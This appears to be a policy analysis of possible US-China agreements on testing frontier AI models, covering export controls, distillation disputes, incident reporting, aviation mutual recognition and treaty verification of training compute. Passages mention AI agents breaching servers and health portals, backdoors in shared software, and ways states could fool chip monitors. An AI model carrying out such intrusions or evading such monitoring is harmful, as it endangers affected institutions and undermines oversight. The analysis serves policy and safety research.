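The chip dispute, already part of the Geneva talks, came up again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump met Xi.

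China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. China has strong countermeasures available because American industry depends on its minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) before the September summit replied more confidently that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

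American policy on chip exports has been somewhat inconsistent. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, though Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few. Trump suggested in an interview that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting chips. Chinese officials negotiating on AI safety may reasonably be unsure whose position represents American policy.

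Export controls on chips also give Chinese officials a reason to reveal little in a safety dialogue. If they told the Americans that a new Chinese model had become much better at hacking, the Americans might conclude that China had too many good chips. American officials have a different reason to hold back, because admitting that testers had missed a serious danger in an American model would give Chinese diplomats a good argument against American leadership on safety.

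Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, according to TAG24. The presidents seem to have done something like this in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. Separate meetings can keep an argument about chips from taking up the time meant for safety, but Chinese officials would still know about the chip controls when they decided how much to say.

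### Accusations of copying, and the June suspension

American complaints about copying create a more direct problem for testing. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, especially if the answers include the reasoning behind them. In the spring of 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Reuters reported in July that protecting intellectual property would be on the September agenda, according to Asia Times.

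Testing a model and copying it through distillation both involve sending it thousands of difficult questions and recording the answers. An American developer that suspects Chinese companies of distillation therefore has good reason to worry about what would happen to the records of a Chinese government test. Strict limits on the number of questions might reassure the developer but could also make the test less informative.

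An American accusation that a particular Chinese model was copied is hard to prove from outside, because models trained on similar public data may give similar answers, and AI-written text is now all over the internet. Beijing has also been guarding its own technology. Shortly before the May summit, it blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

The suspension of Anthropic's two best models in June shows how an American security measure could rule out a joint test with China. The order covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it shut out British testers as well. A joint test would need the Commerce Department to promise in advance not to treat the testers' access as an illegal export. Chinese developers may soon need similar permission from Beijing, if its proposed export rules cover access to models.

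Domestic politics adds to these pressures. In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said of AI that "we have to watch it". His party lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an economist quoted by CNA thought this had made it harder for him to keep promises to China. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese state media had dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to cooperate.

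### Agreement without a shared market

Washington and Beijing could still agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents, because neither would need the other's models to run it. Each government would get information from developers on its own territory, where it has the most power, and decide what to pass on. AI can also cause harm in countries where its developer doesn't sell it. For example, an OpenAI agent can break into a server in Shanghai even though OpenAI refuses to serve customers there.

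Both governments also benefit from the channel immediately. The side that sends a warning reduces the risk of retaliation for an accident, and the side that receives it can protect its networks. Neither has to trust the other much, since a government that gets a false warning can still investigate for itself. A written version of the understanding on military decisions would be similar, because each president would be making a promise about his own forces, but the other side would find it much harder to check.

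Countries outside the talks would not automatically benefit. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. Triolo described this kind of incident, but his threshold covers only the United States and China, so the channel would not have required the United States to warn Australia. South Korea was in a similar position when hackers attacked its banks, reportedly with the help of a DeepSeek model. American allies may hear of a danger through intelligence services, and European law requires developers of the riskiest models on the EU market to report serious incidents. Countries with neither arrangement might first learn of a danger from the news.

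Other countries also have no say over what counts as serious. A threshold based on economic harm, for example, could be set so high that an attack that paralysed a small country's hospitals would not qualify. Russia has come closest to joining the talks. President Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen and said afterwards that the three generally agreed to pay attention to preventing AI's security threats, according to iDNES.cz, but this did not make Russia a party to the channel.

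The rivalry also burdens other countries. Singapore has led much of the Network's joint testing, and Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO, yet companies in all three now need American licences for chips they might otherwise have rented to Chinese customers. On 20 November Trump said he would also forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, but admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

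## What a testing agreement across both jurisdictions could contain

The United States and China could agree on testing in at least five ways. They could exchange test methods, exchange the results of tests that each side runs on its own models, accept each other's testers, have a third country do the testing, or limit training and check that both sides keep to the limits. Each option would generally require both sides to reveal more than the one before it, so governments would learn the least about each other's models from the agreements that are easiest to reach.

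*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper argues that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations are difficult partly because tests for weapons-related abilities draw on sensitive security information. By this reasoning, two rivals could fairly safely write a shared procedure for testing models, but testing a model together would be riskier.

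| Agreement | Who tests | Whose law applies | What crosses the border | What it does about the home-market difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods | Each side, as now | Each side's own | Documents and advice | Nothing directly, though results become easier to compare |
| Common tests at home | Each side's testers, on its own developers' models | Each side's own, which must guarantee access | Tasks, scores and some records | A developer needs no foreign customers, because its own government orders the test |
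| Mutual recognition | Approved testers in the developer's country, with some checks by the other side | Home law for the test, the importing country's law for the sale | Certificates and audit findings | Nothing for a developer that sells only at home |
| Third-country testing | Testers in that country | The third country's, plus the home country's export rules | The model, or access to it | The developer need not give its model to a rival, but still needs a reason to take part |
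| Verified limits on training | Inspectors and devices that both sides accept | A treaty and each side's laws | Information on chips, data centres and training | Solves it in principle, because the limits apply wherever the model is sold |

### Exchanging methods

Bessent expects an exchange of best practices, which would be an agreement of this kind. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols carry little risk because they mostly codify what both sides already know. They suggest working on thresholds for unacceptable risk, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights from theft.

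A government can benefit from giving a rival a safety technique even if it gets nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way to keep AI agents inside a test environment might also be suitable for sharing. Safety methods that also improve performance, such as training on human feedback, are less suitable.

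Common standards can also favour whoever writes them. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests, and that Chinese actors have pushed telecommunications standards that suit them. But they consider outright misuse the exception and think the most influential bodies still work well.

An exchange of methods would give a Chinese home-market developer better instructions for testing, but no duty to follow them.

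### Common tests on each side's own models

To exchange test results, American and Chinese officials would first agree on a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and on the tools and time a model gets. They would also require testers to switch off the model's safeguards. Each government would then test its own developers' new models on these tasks before release and send the scores to the other government. A developer with no foreign customers could take part, because the order to test would come from its own government.

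Both governments would first have to give their testers a legal right to examine unreleased models for severe risks.

Neither side would have much reason to believe the other's scores at first. A government could test a weakened version of the model, give it poor instructions or invent the result. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe three problems that states would have to solve to check each other's evaluations: making sure that the tester has the right model, that the process is secure for both sides, and that the test measures what it should. They warn that the third problem may remain even if engineers solve the first two, because the science of evaluation is immature.

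An easy way to start would be for both sides to run the common test on an open-weight model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3, and compare their scores. Any difference would have to come from the testers' methods, since both would have the same files. Neither government would put a secret model at risk. The Network's joint tests worked in much the same way.

Open weights would also help to expose false reports. If a Chinese developer published a model's weights after its test, American testers could repeat the test and compare their result with the score Beijing had sent. They would probably find a large discrepancy within weeks. Chinese testers could not do this with the leading American models, whose weights are secret and whose makers exclude Chinese users. Since Washington could check many of the Chinese scores, Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a test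 account for one Chinese institute after each American release.

A more serious objection is that the results themselves could be dangerous. Attackers can use a full record of a successful cyberattack to repeat it, and people can learn from questions about pathogens which steps matter. A rival can learn even from a bare score how useful a model might be to the other side's military hackers. The score reveals much less about how the developer built the model, so trade secrets are probably a smaller worry than they would be if the model itself were sent across the border.

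The governments could limit the danger by reporting only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, and by using invented networks so that nobody has to describe real power grids or banks. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, limited disclosure in a similar way. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, so limiting what inspectors can see is evidently not enough to preserve an agreement when relations collapse.

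Some subjects may be too sensitive even for a yes-or-no answer. If Beijing learned that an unreleased American model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, it would know which company's computers to target. Hacking tests on simulated networks are therefore a better first subject than biology. American and British testers already publish results on hacking, so a rival would also learn less from an exchange.

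### Mutual recognition: the example of aircraft

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept the other's tests instead of repeating them. The United States and China already have such an arrangement for aircraft, based on the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, which they signed on 20 October 2005. The treaty refers to the burden of "redundant technical inspections, evaluations, and testing". It did not itself oblige the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) to accept the other's certificates. The two regulators first had to study each other's systems and agree that these were equivalent or compatible enough.

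This took years and did not go smoothly. From 2010 the FAA ran a "shadow certification", in which its staff watched the CAAC certify the ARJ21, a regional jet made by the Chinese company Comac. Govindasamy and Miller reported for Reuters that the regulators fell out over technical and bureaucratic matters in 2014 and that the process ended in early 2015. People close to Comac thought the FAA was delaying the process partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 this way, and that Comac planned a derivative of the plane to meet American standards. The ARJ21 went into service without an American certificate, so it could fly only in China and in countries that accepted the Chinese one.

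The regulators nevertheless agreed on detailed rules two years later, in the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017). These cover aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers and many parts from either jurisdiction. If one regulator checks a product against the other's rules under these procedures, its finding is as valid as the other's own. The regulators also audit samples of each other's work, with visits if necessary, and either can end the arrangement with 60 days' notice.

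A certificate from one country saves the other's regulator repeated work but does not guarantee approval. According to a guide by the FAA (2018), the importing regulator follows one of three procedures. It accepts some parts outright. It approves lower-risk designs without its own technical review, within 35 working days of a complete and paid application. It reviews anything new or risky itself, most fully when it has never assessed that kind of product before. The FAA also publishes a list of subjects on which it wants more confidence in the CAAC, *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, and uses it to decide how closely to look.

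The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the 2017 deal as paving the way for Chinese aircraft to win American certificates and sell worldwide. As of March 2024, however, the ARJ21 still had no FAA certificate after eight years of commercial use, and Comac's larger C919 still needed American and European approval to operate commercially in those markets (Fortune, 2024).

Trust also failed in the other direction. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the model's second fatal accident in less than five months. China and several other countries grounded the plane, while the FAA at first saw "no basis" for doing so (Scott, 2019, *US says 'no basis' to ground Boeing 737 MAX jets after crash*). The FAA reversed itself a day later, citing new evidence from the wreckage that the two crashes were similar (The Regulatory Review, 2019, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*). The United States let the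 plane fly again in December 2020, but China, the last major market to clear it, waited until 2 December 2021 (AP, 2021).

The arrangement survived both disputes. In early 2026 the FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* still directed manufacturers to the 2017 procedures. The arrangement probably lasted because each country could still bar a plane from its airspace. An AI agreement that left both governments free to reject a model would be easier to sign for the same reason, but it would also bind them less.

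### Where AI differs from aircraft

The aviation procedures have a similar home-market difficulty. Regulators do not normally review a foreign design unless there is "demonstrated market interest". Comac has that interest because it wants to sell planes abroad. In AI, recognition might attract a company like Z.ai if it wanted to sell its services to foreign banks and a certificate would reassure them. Developers that sell only in their home market would have no such incentive.

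Keeping a product out also protects a country better in aviation than in AI. An unsafe plane mainly endangers the people on board and under its flight path, so China was largely safe from the 737 MAX once it had closed its airspace. If Washington refused to certify a Chinese model, American hospitals would not be protected in the same way, because a hacker could use the model to attack them from anywhere. And although regulators can ground every plane of a type, they cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them.

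The FAA and CAAC also had unusually similar rulebooks. Both set detailed standards for each kind of aircraft, and many Chinese regulations have the same part numbers as the American ones. American and Chinese AI testers have no comparable standards for severe risks. They would also have to work much faster. The FAA spent about five years watching the certification of one jet, and in that time an AI developer may replace its best model a dozen times. No regulator could study each model for years, so recognition in AI would have to depend on confidence in the testing body and its methods.

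### Testing in a third country

Singapore would be a plausible neutral tester. It has led much of the Network's joint testing and has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. American and Chinese developers would give its testers access to unreleased models, and both governments would receive the same short report. Singapore would have to protect the models from both countries' intelligence services, which would be hard for a small state. Beijing might also doubt its independence, since Singapore now depends on American licences for advanced chips.

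A larger international body might be harder for either side to pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Each country would require tests before its developers release a powerful model, and the agency would harmonise these national systems and monitor whether they work. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

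Offering chips in exchange for inspection would give even a developer that sells only at home a reason to cooperate, because it needs chips even though it doesn't need foreign customers. Of the proposals discussed here, this is the most direct substitute for the leverage of a shared market. But Washington would have to promise China chips that it now withholds for strategic reasons, and China would have to want them enough to accept inspection. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power, and concedes that the case is much weaker otherwise. He thinks such institutions might take years or decades to build.

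Technology might one day do some of the neutral tester's work. Scher and Thiergart describe sealed areas within a chip, called trusted execution environments, that run only code both sides have approved. A Chinese developer could load its model, American testers could load their questions, and neither would see the other's material. The system could also check that the model tested was the same one the developer later deployed. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but thought existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, which is the threat here. They also discuss data centres that both sides trust not to leak, but call these "a tall order".

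### Checking limits on training

A government could keep every promise about testing and still train a second, more dangerous model in secret, so some researchers want to monitor the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this job into two parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. Inspectors must confirm that each side's declared use of large computing clusters followed the rules, and that there was no large undeclared use. The rules could require developers to test, before any wide release, whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction.

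From existing research and 18 expert interviews, they derive six layers of verification. Each could in principle catch violations without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and distrust of chip suppliers. Older chips may need replacing |
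| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| External sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the trusted computers do not yet exist |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
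| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Each side's agencies look for violations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get around the chip and device layers until those have been substantially researched and tested. Scher and Thiergart find that the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied need years of research. They point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately. The obstacle would then be political, because both governments would have to open their most valuable data centres to a rival.

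Even the methods that need no new technology, such as whistleblowing, face legal problems. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would risk a long prison sentence, and an American who did the same might face espionage charges. Both governments would have to give legal protection to people they would now prosecute. Baker and colleagues examine ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but a government that has decided to cheat is unlikely to honour those protections.

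Bucknall and colleagues still consider verification one of the better subjects for joint research, mainly because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. For example, an inspector needs only a yes or no to check whether a model was trained on a dataset the developer has already declared, whereas finding out what data was used would mean uncovering the developer's secrets. Verification still has risks. Visitors to a data centre can learn about its hardware and security, and a government that helps design a monitoring device could build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices openly and paying people who find flaws in them.

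The two governments could begin this research before agreeing on any limits. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists used the Joint Verification Experiment to work together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped later arms control. American and Chinese scientists could jointly test a chip monitor on a small cluster that contains nothing secret.

Monitoring chips would leave important gaps. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and a criminal who runs or alters a downloaded model would be far below that scale. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a rule that does little to reduce the danger.

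### A US-China agreement to halt progress

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that also published Scher and Thiergart's study. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable until researchers know how to control it. The coalition would build up to these very strict limits in stages.

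The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek V3, which was released before 2025, would have been illegal because it used more than three times the limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

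The limit on computing alone would not be enough, because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects.

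One argument for including both countries is that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. The limits would apply to every large developer regardless of where it sells its models, so developers that sell only in their home market would be fully covered.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, cost companies and investors money, risk leaks through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would find the agreement much worse. The restrictions on research are a particular weakness,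 because it would be far harder for inspectors to tell whether a small group of mathematicians is working on a forbidden idea than to count chips.

The agreement would also preserve access to existing AI, so criminals could keep using models they have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. It seems unlikely to appear soon in the United States, since Trump has said that the country will not slow AI development.

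### What a delay would cost the leader

Most of the milder agreements would still require a delay before release, which American officials resist. The effect of that delay on the American lead depends on whether both sides test. Suppose American developers lead by four months, about the gap that CAISI found between GLM-5.3 and the best American models on cyber tasks. If only the American side adds a six-week test before each release, its lead shrinks by about a third. If both sides add the test, every release comes six weeks later and the gap is still four months.

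The Chinese side might agree to a test and then secretly skip it. If *d* is the length of the test and *p* is the chance that the other side skips its test without being caught, the leader loses *p* × *d* of its lead on average. The figures below are illustrative and assume a lead of four months. The 30-day row matches the maximum period for early access under Trump's June order, and the 60-day row matches the longest review in the American AI Security Act.

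| Length of test | Share of lead used if only the leader tests | Average loss if *p* is 10% | Average loss if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 3 days | 15 days |
| 6 weeks | 35% | 4 days | 21 days |
| 60 days | 49% | 6 days | 30 days |
| 12 weeks | 69% | 8 days | 42 days |

The leader can therefore accept a short test even if it strongly suspects cheating, but it needs much more confidence that the other side will comply before accepting a 12-week test. A larger lead also makes a test easier to accept. With the eight-month overall gap that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a six-week test that only the leader ran would shorten its lead by about 17%.

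These figures assume that developers keep working on their next model while testers examine the finished one. If each test also stopped that work, a leader that tested alone would lose its four-month lead by the third release. But if Chinese developers learn partly by copying the answers of released American models, a later American release would slow them too, and the leader would lose less.

A government deciding whether to join must also consider what it would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both race. In the paper's table, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

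In the case of testing, a government that joins and complies gets 3 points if its rival is honest and none if its rival secretly cheats. If *p* is the chance of secret cheating, that averages 3 × (1 − *p*). If the government refuses to join, neither side tests and it gets 2 points, so joining is better as long as *p* is below one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, and this threshold does depend on the exact values. If joint testing were worth only 2.2 points, the government would have to believe that *p* was below about 9%. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be better when the expected benefit of testing is small.

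Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prisoner's dilemma makes racing look more attractive than it is. They argue that a race would increase the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that being first might not bring lasting dominance. They also point out that a country can influence whether its rival races, for example by offering to cooperate. A delay for testing may also have some benefit of its own. If American testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks, the six weeks give American hospitals time to repair their systems, whether or not China has tested anything.
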